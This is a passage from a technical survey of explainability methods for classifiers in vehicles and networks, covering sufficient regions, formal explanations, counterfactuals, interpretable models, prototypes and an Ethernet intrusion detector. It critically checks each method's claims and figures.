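The error rate rose from 2.60% to 4.38%, so the smaller network made about two-thirds more mistakes, though the paper calls the loss of accuracy slight. That may be acceptable for sorting recordings that an engineer will look at anyway, but much less so for a monitor in a moving car.

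Dropping 14 signals can hardly explain why training took less than a quarter of the time, if the rest of the network stayed the same. It shrinks only the first layer, from 2,336 adjustable numbers to 992, while the later layers have hundreds of thousands. Test time fell by only 9%, which fits a network that is barely smaller. Perhaps training stopped after fewer rounds. The team also reports no comparison with ten signals chosen at random, so it is unclear how much the attributions contributed to the result.

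None of the three faulty sensors is among the 24 signals the paper lists, so the network had to recognise each fault from its effects on other signals. A wrong pedal reading should soon affect the throttle and the engine's power. It is harder to see how a wrong steering angle would affect fuel flow and exhaust readings, although the network recognised 88% of the steering-angle faults.

One possible reason is that the network had learned to recognise particular drives. For fault location, the team cut the recordings into windows of 500 readings, each starting 10 readings after the last, so neighbouring windows shared 98% of their readings. The paper describes dividing the windows into training and test sets afterwards. If that division was random, most test windows had near-copies in the training set, and the 97.40% result is weak evidence of how the network would perform on a new drive. Assigning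 each drive entirely to either the training set or the test set would settle the question.

With those doubts in mind, engineers could use the ranking to decide which signals to record and plot first. The team also ranked the signals separately for each fault location, which they expect to help with root-cause analysis, though they did not try this with engineers. None of the faulty sensors was an input, so the top signal can at best be a symptom, and replacing the part it measures could waste money.

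The averages also cannot explain a particular alarm, because they do not show when anything happened. But the attribution methods compute a score for every moment before averaging, so an engineer can keep those scores for the recording in question. On a test rig, unlike on the road, the engineer can also record a baseline by repeating an automated drive without the fault, then copy the matching stretch of each signal into the faulty recording and see which one makes the alarm go away.

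## Finding what suffices for a decision and what would change it

An attribution for the "speed limit 30" sign assigns 0.5 to the digits and 0.3 to the rim, but doesn't show whether the classification requires both. Suppose the classifier outputs "30" whenever the score is above 0.5. The score is 0.6 with only the digits visible and 0.4 with only the rim visible, so the digits alone are enough to keep the class, but the rim alone is not. The attribution also doesn't show how the sign would have to change to get a different class.

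Both questions have exact forms. Write $c(x)$ for the class of input $x$, and $x_S$ for the input with only part $S$ left and a baseline everywhere else. Then $S$ is a sufficient region if

$$c(x_S) = c(x)$$

and it is minimal if no smaller part of $S$ is also sufficient. A counterfactual is the nearest input with a different class $y'$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') = y' \neq c(x)$$

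where $d$ is some measure of distance. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) posed the second problem for pictures: how could an image change so that the system would output a specified other class?

The part of an input that suffices for a decision can differ from the part that must change to alter it. If either the digits or the rim of a speed-limit sign is enough for the classifier to output "30", the digits alone are a minimal sufficient region, but changing the class requires altering both.

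### The part of a picture that keeps the class

A photograph has too many pixels for software to try every combination. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that even confirming a given region is minimal is intractable in general. Their tool, ReX, therefore approximates minimal regions. It needs only the predicted class, not the scores.

ReX ranks pixels by responsibility, a measure from the formal theory of causation. If the smallest minimal sufficient region that contains a pixel has $n$ parts, the pixel's responsibility is $1/n$. A pixel that belongs to no such region has a responsibility of zero. The digits and the rim each have a responsibility of 1/2 for a classifier that needs both, and of 1 for a classifier that needs only one or the other. Shapley values, by contrast, were identical for those two classifiers.

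(The printed algorithm doesn't match this definition. It counts how many other regions one must hide before hiding this one changes the class, which swaps the two values. The paper's worked example follows the definition, so anyone reimplementing ReX should check the released code.)

To estimate responsibility, ReX cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them. Suppose the two left rectangles are enough to keep the original class when both are visible, but neither is enough alone. Each then gets a responsibility of 1/2. ReX next cuts the upper one into four while leaving the lower one visible, then does the reverse. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility. A cut through the middle of the sign can distort the ranking, so by default ReX averages over 20 random starting cuts. Finally,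 it masks the whole picture and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original class.

That last step runs on the classifier itself, so the region ReX returns is sufficient with the baseline it used. It may not be minimal, though. If the ranking put the rim first, ReX would restore the rim, then the digits, and return both. The region may also not be sufficient with another baseline, such as grey instead of black. If the classifier already assigns the class to a blank picture, as could easily happen with a class like "no hazard", the region is empty.

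Chockler and colleagues say that ReX's regions average 3% to 5% of the image, which is true for two of the three networks they tested. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, ReX's regions averaged 3.3%, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 10.3% for RISE after the same pixel-restoring step. For ViT, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, ReX's averages ranged from 14% to 22%. ReX took about 6 seconds per picture in total, while RISE took about 10 seconds to produce its map alone.

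Most pictures have more than one sufficient region. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre was enough for "bus", while the front tyre was enough only with a sliver of the rear one. A picture of a starfish had four separate regions, each sufficient alone. An engineer checking whether the stop-sign detector depends on a white line may therefore need more than one search. If ReX shows that the line alone is sufficient, the engineer has found the shortcut. If it returns a piece of the sign, the line may also be sufficient, so the engineer has to hide the sign and search again. ReX would first need adapting to detectors, which its developers list as future work along with a version fast enough for vehicles.

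### Proofs for tree models

ReX tries one way of filling in the hidden part. For some classifiers, software can cover every way.

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of threshold questions, and methods such as XGBoost add up the scores of many trees. They suit data that come as a table of features, such as summaries of network traffic. A set $E$ of features is a valid explanation if fixing their values settles the class, whatever the other features do:

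$$x'_i = x_i \ \text{for all } i \in E \quad \Longrightarrow \quad c(x') = c(x) \quad \text{for every input } x'$$

An explanation $E$ is minimal if, after dropping any feature from it, the remaining features no longer guarantee the class. VoTE-XAI, a tool for tree models, starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. It leaves a feature out if the remaining ones still guarantee the class, which it checks using abstract interpretation, meaning it runs the model on ranges of values instead of single ones.

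A decision tree might flag a CAN message as an attack if its identifier is unknown or if it arrives less than 5 milliseconds after the previous one. If a message with an unknown identifier arrives after 2 milliseconds, the identifier and the gap are each a minimal explanation, and the tool finds whichever one it did not try to drop first. A minimal explanation contains no superfluous features, but there may be others, possibly with fewer features. An explanation must hold for every combination of the other features' values, including combinations that no real network would produce, so it may include a feature only to rule out impossible traffic.

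In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) compared VoTE-XAI with SHAP for explaining detected attacks on mobile phone networks. They trained XGBoost on three datasets and explained 268 correctly detected attacks.

| Dataset | Features in total | Features per SHAP explanation | Features per VoTE-XAI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD (floods and port scans) | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
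| MSA (attacks on signalling) | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP (floods inside the core network) | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The comparison of explanation lengths favours VoTE-XAI because it counts every feature with a positive SHAP score, however small, whereas an analyst would normally look at only the top five or ten. VoTE-XAI took 0.001 to 0.002 seconds to produce one explanation, and SHAP took about 0.03 seconds. Finding all the minimal explanations of an alert took up to 9 seconds on the two smaller datasets. With 478 features, it took about 17 hours for a single type of attack, so the team set a one-hour limit.

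VoTE-XAI's explanations included all of SHAP's top features, but SHAP gave almost no weight to several features that VoTE-XAI nearly always used. One was the time-to-live value of packets coming back from the destination, which appeared in 97% of the minimal explanations for one kind of port scan but had an average SHAP score of zero. This may be partly because SHAP averages over the values a feature usually takes, while VoTE-XAI considers every possible value. If a feature appears in all the minimal explanations of an alert, then changing that feature alone to some value, possibly one that is very rare in practice, would cancel the alert, because otherwise the remaining features would be enough and one of the minimal explanations would leave it out.

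Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, the latter a co-author of VoTE-XAI, stress that its explanations are correct only relative to the model. On the MSA data, the model flagged 34 of 186 harmless samples as attacks, and a proof of why it did so would be as sound as one for a correct classification. Both methods also ranked "Seq", described as a flow sequence number, highly for nearly every attack in 5G-NIDD. A sequence number has no obvious connection with floods or scans. It may indicate which part of the recording a flow came from, in which case both methods' explanations correctly show that the model uses a shortcut.

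### Why the nearest change is usually noise

The classifier that reports "locked" if any reading is below 5 km/h gives that label to the wheel-speed series 20, 20, 0, 0, 20, 20. The nearest series it labels "normal" is 20, 20, 5, 5, 20, 20. This counterfactual shows the threshold exactly, which no attribution did, but it still looks like a wheel that nearly stopped. A counterfactual is just across the classifier's boundary, so it need not be typical of its new class.

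Pictures are worse. Suppose a classifier adds up the 12,288 numbers in a 64-pixel crop of a sign with weights of about 0.01 in size, and someone shifts every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by

$$12{,}288 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 1.2$$

which may well be enough to change the class, although nobody would see a shift of less than three brightness levels out of 255. Such pictures are known as adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that they are formally equivalent to counterfactual explanations, and locate the difference in meaning: a useful counterfactual changes something people have a concept for. The speckle is a true fact about the classifier, and a worrying one, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the classifier read the digits.

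The usual remedy is to search only among pictures that look real. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce pictures while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from photographs. The two train against each other until the generated pictures are hard to tell from real ones. The generator makes each picture $G(z)$ from a list of numbers $z$, so the software can search for a small change to $z$ instead of to the pixels. Such a change alters things like the colour of a traffic light, because the generator can hardly produce speckle.

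### Counterfactual driving scenes

Researchers at Valeo, a car-parts supplier, built two such tools for driving, STEEX and OCTET. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), STEEX changes the style of a scene while keeping its structure, and OCTET can also move objects. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) shows how to use them. If a model has decided that the car cannot move to the left lane, the tool draws a similar scene in which the model would decide that it can. The user can also restrict the change to the road or to one yellow car.

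Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, in *SAFE*, object to letting the user choose, because the change nearest to the boundary may lie somewhere else in the scene. They let a Grad-CAM map $s$ choose instead. Their generator takes a picture $x$, its map and the desired class, and produces a new picture $x'$. Training penalises it for pictures that look artificial, for missing the desired class, for failing to turn $x'$ back into $x$, and for changes outside the salient area:

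$$L_{\text{fuse}} = \lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - s) \rVert_1$$

The test used a network that classifies street scenes as "go" or "stop". Validity is the share of generated pictures that the network assigns to the desired class. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

| Method | Validity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 56.4% | 19.3 |
| AttentionGAN | 55.1% | 28.9 |
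| SAFE | 93.8% | 28.5 |
| STEEX | 97.3% | 61.4 |
| OCTET | 96.1% | 55.0 |

StarGAN and AttentionGAN are general tools for turning one kind of picture into another. SAFE changed the predicted class far more often than they did, but less often than Valeo's STEEX and OCTET. Samadi and colleagues copied the STEEX and OCTET figures from the original papers instead of rerunning the tools, so the gap in FID may partly reflect different set-ups.

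SAFE's changes may not be minimal. It changed pixels by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.009 for AttentionGAN, although AttentionGAN failed nearly half the time. When the penalty on changes outside the salient area was made five times stronger, SAFE's average change rose to 0.026, although according to the paper a stronger penalty brings the result closer to the original. The generator also produces its image in a single pass, without searching for the closest one that works.

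In one example, SAFE changed the network's decision from "stop" to "go" by fading out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turning a street sign into a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues conclude from such pictures that the driving network had learned to attend to relevant features. This reasoning is partly circular, because the penalty had pushed the changes into the area Grad-CAM marked, and Grad-CAM can mark places the network never used. The picture also doesn't show which of the three changes mattered, but an engineer can find out by undoing them one at a time and rerunning the network.

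Some evidence suggests that counterfactuals help people understand a classifier. Zablocki reports a test with a classifier that decided whether a car could turn right and was deliberately flawed so that obstacles on the left influenced it as well as those on the right. None of the 20 people who saw no explanations noticed the flaw, while 65% of the 20 who saw counterfactuals did. The people who saw counterfactuals also predicted the classifier's decisions correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the other group. The groups were small, and the flaw involved cars, which a generator trained on street scenes draws well.

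### Redrawing a region without changing the class

Thakur and Fischmeister use a generator for the opposite purpose, to find out how much the important region can vary while the class stays the same. They draw a box around the salient part of a picture, delete what is inside, and search for generated content that fits the surroundings and that the discriminator scores as realistic. Pixels near the box count most in measuring the fit. They repeat the search from 64 random starting points and call the resulting versions that keep their class alternate explanations.

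For a traffic sign, this could show that the classifier accepts a faded rim or a tilted digit. The explanation resembles a sufficient region, except that it replaces the important part with realistic content and keeps the rest of the picture.

According to the abstract, the method can reconstruct the salient part "with a classification accuracy of 89%", but no experiment in the paper produces this number. The detailed results concern one picture of a lynx, which the classifier originally recognised with a score of about 62%. The redrawn versions that the classifier labelled "lynx" averaged about 64%. This average excludes any failures among the 64 versions, so it cannot show how reliable the redrawing is. Even a true 89% would not show that the redrawn region mattered, because any filling would pass if the lynx's body outside the box were enough for the class.

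Thakur and Fischmeister noticed a dark blob near the nose and mouth in most of the successful versions and concluded that this area is essential. But the generator might put a blob there regardless, and checking the failed versions would help test this. They also found that smaller boxes gave more successes, as expected when more of the real lynx remains. Filling the box with plain grey would be a good control. If the predicted class stays the same, the redrawn versions are very weak evidence about the region.

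### Borrowing from a real recording

Changes to a signal can stay realistic without a generator if they are copied from real training examples of another class. Native Guide, a method for time series, finds the training example of a different class that is nearest to the recording. It then copies a segment of that example into the recording, starting where an attribution for the example is strongest, and lengthens the segment until the predicted class changes.

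Suppose the nearest "normal" series to 20, 20, 0, 0, 20, 20 is 21, 20, 20, 19, 20, 20. Copying only its third reading into the original gives 20, 20, 20, 0, 20, 20, which is still "locked". Copying the third and fourth gives 20, 20, 20, 19, 20, 20, which is "normal". This changes the readings much more than raising both to 5 would, but a mechanic would recognise the result as readings from a healthy wheel.

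The copied stretch can still be unrealistic where it joins the rest, for example if the car was travelling at 60 km/h in one recording and 30 km/h in the other. With several signals, copying the wheel speed without the brake pressure may create a combination that no car ever produced. If the training data contain no similar recording of the other class, the nearest one will differ in many ways unrelated to the fault.

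Jalali, Rauber and Lampert applied a simpler version of the idea to machine health. They used a recurrent network to classify stretches of readings from 218 simulated aircraft engines as healthy or unhealthy. Each engine starts healthy and runs with injected faults until it breaks down. They grouped the recordings into clusters using dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two series after stretching and compressing them in time to find the best match. An engineer who asks about a stretch labelled "unhealthy" sees it next to the nearest unhealthy cluster and the nearest healthy one.

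The method shows what a healthy engine looks like, but it doesn't establish which difference changed the class, because it doesn't copy a segment and rerun the network. To narrow this down, Jalali and colleagues trained small decision trees on summary features of the clusters. The most influential features were the average values at the beginning and end of the signal. The trees are separate models, so their rules hold for the network only as far as the two agree. In the published example, they agreed completely for one engine.

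### Too many answers, and a generator that hides some

A recording or street scene usually has many counterfactuals. Zablocki's tool gives different pictures for the same decision depending on whether the user picks the road, the yellow car or nothing. All of them may be true of the classifier, just as several regions of the starfish were each sufficient. But someone who sees only one may take it for the sole reason, which is partly why Priyadershi and colleagues gave counterfactuals half marks for hazard identification.

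A more serious problem is that the generator may be unable to produce the feature that caused the error. If a white sticker makes the classifier misread a stop sign, a generator trained on clean signs will probably never draw the sticker, and the search will return a more ordinary change, such as a parked van in front of the sign. When features usually occur together, generators also change them together. In one of Zablocki's examples, cars appeared on both sides of the road, but the buildings also moved closer, the sky became cloudier and the dashboard became brighter.

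The engineer can manage the first problem by generating several counterfactuals and choosing among them according to the question. To tell a sensor fault from a locked wheel, the engineer needs a counterfactual that the classifier labels "locked wheel", even if one with another label is closer to the original input. An investigator replaying a crash would choose counterfactuals whose changes could have happened on that road.

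When counterfactuals change several things at once, Valeo's GIFT method can test the changes separately. It collects counterfactuals for many pictures and has a vision-language model describe what changed in each. A language model then lists factors that might explain the class, which for "cannot turn right" included traffic in the left lane, a wet road and a bright dashboard. Image-editing software adds or removes one factor at a time, and GIFT measures how much the classification changes, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (a perfect effect). Traffic in the left lane scored 47, which exposed the planted flaw. Zablocki reports that everyone who saw GIFT's explanations found the flaw, but doesn't say how many people saw them.

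Separate edits deal with coincidences, but they test only factors that the counterfactuals suggested. GIFT would also miss the sticker if the generator never drew one. To find such failures, engineers need methods that don't rely on the generator, namely the unconstrained search, which finds the speckle, and direct tests with stickers, dirt and glare. If a search with the generator finds no realistic change that fools the classifier, the generator may be unable to draw one.

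## Choosing a classifier whose decisions can be read directly

The methods described so far are ways to find out what a finished classifier did. An engineer can avoid part of that work by choosing a classifier that a person can follow, such as the rule that outputs "locked" if any wheel-speed reading is below 5 km/h.

### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted to make it useful to someone or to respect known facts about the subject. For example, it might have only a few conditions, or a score that never falls when a certain input rises.

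Rudin argues that no explanation can match a black box completely, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. Even when an explanation agrees with the model, it may use different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never used race. She also criticizes saliency maps for leaving out what the network does with the highlighted part of the image. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

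The argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the classifier, such as LIME's weighted sum. It is weaker against tests on the classifier itself, because their results are incomplete rather than wrong, which is a less serious fault. If an engineer covers a sign and the score falls, no second model is involved that could disagree with the classifier. VoTE-XAI's proofs also don't reproduce the whole model, but each is exact for one decision.

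Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. On re-arrest data from Florida, a list of three if-then rules was about as accurate as a proprietary tool with more than 130 factors.

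Both examples use tables whose columns, unlike pixels, already mean something to a person, such as age or the year a cable was laid. Rudin limits her claim mainly to data with meaningful features and accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks some interpretability can be built into vision networks without losing accuracy. For signals, Ferfoglia concedes in a doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Time Series Classification via Temporal Logic Embeddings*, that hand-written rules may fail to capture how variable real recordings are. Wheel speeds fall between table columns and pixels, because each reading is a physical quantity but no single reading reveals the 8 Hz ripple of an off-centre sensor ring. A short rule can detect this fault only if someone adds the ripple's strength as a feature or software learns it.

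Finding a good short rule also takes work. Rudin describes the search as a trade-off between errors and size:

$$\min_f\ \big(\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of conditions}\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra condition has to remove at least one error per hundred examples. If only 5 recordings in 1,000 contain a fault, no condition can do that, and the best rule is to label every recording normal. Anyone using this formula for rare faults therefore has to penalize missed faults much more than false alarms, or choose a far smaller $\lambda$.

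### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short pattern that helps tell classes apart. Training software usually takes candidate patterns from the recordings themselves and keeps the most useful ones. To classify a new signal $x$, it slides the shapelet $s$, which has $m$ readings, along the signal and records the smallest distance:

$$d(s, x) = \min_t \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} (x_{t+j-1} - s_j)^2}$$

Suppose the shapelet is 20, 0, 0, representing a wheel speed that suddenly drops to zero, and the signal is 20, 19, 1, 0, 18. The shapelet can be placed at three positions along the signal.

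| Readings compared with 20, 0, 0 | 20, 19, 1 | 19, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 19.0 | 1.4 | 26.2 |

The smallest distance is 1.4, compared with 12 for a car that brakes normally, with readings of 20, 16, 12, 8, 4. A classifier that reports a fault when the distance is below 5 classifies both correctly, and the engineer can check its decision by drawing the shapelet over the stretch it matched.

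The distance still contains assumptions that the drawing doesn't show. If the same sensor fails at 60 km/h, the readings 60, 0, 0 are 40 away from the shapelet, so the classifier misses the fault. Rescaling every stretch to the same average and spread would fix this, but then 20, 19, 19 would also match the shapelet perfectly. The classifier would report a harmless dip of 1 km/h as a dead sensor, so the engineer has to decide whether the size of the drop matters.

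When there are many shapelets, the software passes all the distances to a second classifier. If that classifier is a large collection of decision trees, it is hard to follow how the shapelets combine, even though each one is easy to draw.

### Rules about time

Temporal logic can express conditions that a single pattern cannot, such as how long something lasts or what happens in the meantime. Signal temporal logic, the usual version for physical systems, adds time intervals to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment in this interval" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "throughout this interval". A rule for a dead left front sensor could be

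$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,1.8]}\ \mathbf{G}_{[0,\,0.1]}\ \big(v_1 \le 5\ \wedge\ v_2 \ge 50\ \wedge\ b \le 10\big)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the left and right front wheels in km/h and $b$ is the brake pressure in bar. The rule reports a fault if, at some moment in the first 1.8 seconds, the left reading is at most 5 and stays there for a tenth of a second while the right wheel keeps turning fast and the driver is hardly braking. It therefore states how the signals have to combine, which a map of individual readings leaves the reader to guess.

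The logic also measures by how much a signal satisfies a rule, which is called robustness. Each condition has a margin. "And" takes the smallest margin, $\mathbf{G}$ takes the smallest over time, and $\mathbf{F}$ takes the largest over time. If the readings during the dip are 0 km/h, 60 km/h and 2 bar, the margins are 5, 10 and 8, so the rule holds with a robustness of 5. If the wheel has locked on ice with the brakes at 40 bar, the pressure margin is −30 and the rule fails. Because the margins mix speeds and pressures, robustness depends on the units. In megapascals, the pressure margin of 8 bar becomes 0.8, which makes brake pressure look like the condition closest to failing.

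An engineer can write such a rule by hand, but STELLE, the classifier Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) present in *Guided by Stars*, uses rules generated by software. The software draws short formulas at random and keeps those that behave differently from one another on a set of sample signals. For each formula, STELLE measures how a recording relates to it and how unusual the recording's robustness would be in the other classes. A small neural network then uses these numbers to choose a class. A typical explanation is $\mathbf{F}_{[30,40]}(x_1 \ge 2.156)$, which means that signal $x_1$ reaches at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40.

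STELLE's explanations are less built-in than they appear. The software uses integrated gradients to find which formulas mattered to the network. It then adjusts their thresholds, negates any formula that the recording doesn't satisfy, and simplifies the result, so the printed rule may differ from anything the network used. On three datasets, every rule for a single recording separated that recording from all training recordings of other classes. But this test compares the rules with the true labels, not the network's output, so a rule could pass and still misdescribe the network.

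For rules that describe a whole class, the team deliberately used the true labels to keep out the model's own biases. This suits someone studying the signals, but an engineer checking whether the model has learned a shortcut needs to see those biases. The rules can also be long. On the Epilepsy dataset, which records the movements of people walking, running, sawing or mimicking a seizure, the rules for a class averaged about 100 symbols after simplification.

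### How much accuracy is lost

STELLE's average accuracy on ten public datasets was 0.64, compared with 0.74 for a shapelet classifier and 0.79 for one of the stronger black-box methods. An average error of 36% instead of 21% is a large difference, although Ferfoglia and colleagues describe it as no substantial loss. The averages also don't show how much the results depend on the task.

| Dataset | STELLE | Shapelets | InceptionTime | ResNet |
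|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cricket (umpires' gestures) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ERing (finger gestures) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hand movement from brain signals | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Ethanol concentration | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Shapelets matched the deep networks InceptionTime and ResNet on two of the five datasets and beat them by more than 50 percentage points on ethanol concentration, where the classes probably differ in small local details of a spectrum. On a handwriting dataset, however, shapelets scored only 0.29, while a plain nearest-neighbour method scored 0.61. Whether readable features lower performance therefore depends on the task, and Rudin's claim holds when someone has found features that suit it. None of these ten tasks involves a vehicle, so a carmaker has to run its own comparison.

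### Replacing stretches of signal with codes

A classifier can also classify a signal from a short sequence of codes. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to compress each stretch of 25 readings into one code from a fixed list and to reconstruct the stretch from that code. A second network classifies the sequence of codes. The two-second wheel-speed recording would become 8 codes, each covering a quarter of a second, and an engineer could decode one to see the shape it represents.

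The explanations are still post-hoc because they come from attribution methods such as LIME and RISE, but these methods score 8 codes instead of 200 moments. The codes also make it easier to choose a baseline, because the software sometimes replaces a code with a special "unknown" code during training, and the classifier learns to treat it as missing information. Replacing wheel speeds with zeros made the input look like a stopped wheel.

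The encoder that chooses the codes is a neural network, so a reader can see which code it chose but not why. A simpler scheme, SAX, avoids this by averaging each stretch and turning the average into a symbol. Attribution methods agreed with one another about as well on SAX symbols as on the learned codes, and slightly better on two of the three datasets (machine-tool vibrations and welding currents). Some of the benefit may therefore come from having fewer things to rank. However, averaging hides fast changes, including the 8 Hz ripple.

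Hahn and colleagues claim that the codes don't reduce accuracy, though their tables report how scores decline as the software removes information, not plain accuracy. They also propose checking an explanation by taking the stretch that the attribution ranks highest, finding training recordings with the same codes in the same place, and counting how many belong to the same class. If 40 recordings match and 36 of them contain the fault, the result is 90%. They hope this will distinguish meaningful patterns from misleading correlations, but it can't do so reliably, because a shortcut by definition predicts the label in the training data and would get a high result too.

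### Prototypes in images

ProtoPNet, a 2019 network, is meant to make the last step of image classification readable. It learns a set of prototypes for each class. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) describes each prototype as a sample patch that represents a feature of the class. For traffic signs, one prototype might be a "3" and another an "8". *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) summarises the resulting evidence as "this region looks like that prototype".

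A convolutional network first turns the picture into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. The software compares every cell with every prototype. According to Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, the similarity at distance $d$ is

$$\text{sim} = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \eta}$$

where $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives about 0.7. Each prototype keeps only its best match in the picture. That similarity counts with a weight of 1 towards the prototype's own class and −0.5 towards every other class. If the best matches for "3" and "8" are 2.4 and 0.7, the class "30" gets $2.4 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = 2.05$ and the class "80" gets $0.7 - 0.5 \times 2.4 = -0.5$.

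The sum is easy to follow, but the picture that goes with it can mislead. To show which patch matched, the software enlarges the grid of similarities and draws a box around the top 10%. But each cell in the grid is computed from a much larger area of the image than the box covers, so a prototype could be displayed as the digit "3" even though its match depends partly on the road behind the sign.

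Sacha and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. They left everything inside the box unchanged and searched for changes outside it that would weaken the match. If the box showed what the network compared, these changes would have no effect. In one example, the prototype's similarity fell by 75%, and in another, the box moved to a different part of the picture. Because the team searched for the most damaging changes, the test shows that the surroundings can affect the match, but not that they usually do. A developer can measure the effect of ordinary surroundings by pasting the same sign into different street scenes and comparing the similarities.

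The team also proposes training the network to give the same similarity map when everything outside the box is hidden, and hiding random rectangles in training pictures to make the prototypes more local. Even then, what looks alike to the network may not look alike to a person. Sacha and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG compression, which viewers hardly notice, disturbed the matches. This matters for vehicles because an investigator may have only the compressed copy of a frame.

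### Named concepts

A concept bottleneck model bases its decisions on named properties instead of image patches. One part of the model estimates properties of the picture, such as "round", "red rim" and "digit 3", and a second part chooses the class from those estimates alone. If the model classifies a 30 sign as 80, the engineer can correct the estimate for "digit 3". If the class then changes to 30, the mistake was in recognising the digit.

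This only works if the estimate for "digit 3" comes from the digit. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) tests something similar on pictures in which people had marked parts such as a bird's wing. For each marked point, it checks whether any of the ten learned prototypes most similar to that part of the picture names the part. At least one did for 66% of the points on birds, 70% on other animals and 84% on cars. Some failures are only due to wording, because "solid orange feather" may describe a wing correctly without naming it. But the test is also fairly lenient, because it allows ten attempts per point.

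A correctly named estimate can also carry other information. If round signs in the training pictures usually stand beside a white line, the model may produce 0.97 for "round" when the line is present and 0.93 when it's absent, and the second part can learn to use that difference. The engineer would see a high value for "round" in both cases. Rounding every estimate to yes or no removes such hidden signals but may reduce accuracy.

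### An intrusion detector that scores surprise

Some newer cars use Ethernet, which is faster than CAN and carries several kinds of traffic, including camera video and clock signals. Kim and Jeong (2026), in *X-SPUR*, built an intrusion detector for these networks whose alarm score also indicates where in a message the problem is. Software writes out each packet's fields, such as its length and port numbers, as text and splits the text into tokens. Like a language model, a neural network with 98.5 million parameters then learns from normal traffic to predict each token from the ones before it.

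When a token $x_j$ arrives, the detector calculates its surprisal from the probability $p$ that the network had given it:

$$\text{surprisal}(x_j) = -\ln p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

A token with $p = 0.5$ has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with $p = 0.001$ has a surprisal of 6.9. The detector processes windows of ten packets, limited to 256 tokens. Averaging over the whole window would dilute a short attack. If 12 of 255 scored tokens had a surprisal of 6.9 and the rest had 0.1, the average would be only 0.42. X-SPUR therefore computes one average over the top 5% of tokens, which is 6.9 in this example, and another over the top 3%. It smooths both scores over 63 neighbouring windows, expresses each as a number of standard deviations from what is normal for that kind of traffic, and uses the larger deviation as the alarm score.

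To explain an alarm, the software averages the surprisal of the tokens in each field. This shows an analyst which fields were unusual, which is much more useful than the label "attack" alone. During a flood of fake CAN messages sent over Ethernet, the destination port stood out because the attacker used port 60000, which never occurs in the normal traffic. Its surprisal was close to 12, which corresponds to a probability of about 6 in a million. When the attacker replayed old messages with valid addresses and ports, only the message content stood out.

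However, the alarm and the explanation use different numbers. Kim and Jeong say that the field scores come before the smoothing and the deviation check. Because of the smoothing, an unremarkable window can raise an alarm when its neighbours are suspicious. A deviation in either direction also counts, so traffic that is too predictable can raise an alarm, and a list of the most surprising fields would then point the analyst to the wrong place. An analyst should therefore see whether the score was too high or too low, along with the fields from the neighbouring windows.

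X-SPUR detects attacks accurately. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a random attack window gets a higher score than a random normal one. On the public TOW-IDS dataset, X-SPUR's AUC is 0.9987, compared with 0.9969 for AERO, an earlier detector with 289,000 parameters. Kim and Jeong call the difference marginal, and X-SPUR may have no advantage, because its AUC averaged 0.9939 when they trained it five more times with different random seeds. X-SPUR also missed 15.8% of windows with injected video frames, while AERO missed 2.4%. The injected frames mainly change counters and a timestamp that are hard to predict even in normal traffic.

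The team set the alarm threshold from normal traffic but used the test labels to decide how strict it should be, choosing the setting that best balanced precision and recall. Both were about 0.98. A carmaker has no labels for future attacks, so it can't tune the threshold this way and should expect somewhat worse results. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold but does depend on the smoothing. The team chose 63 windows because this gave the highest AUC, and since the validation data contain no attacks, that choice must have relied on test labels too.

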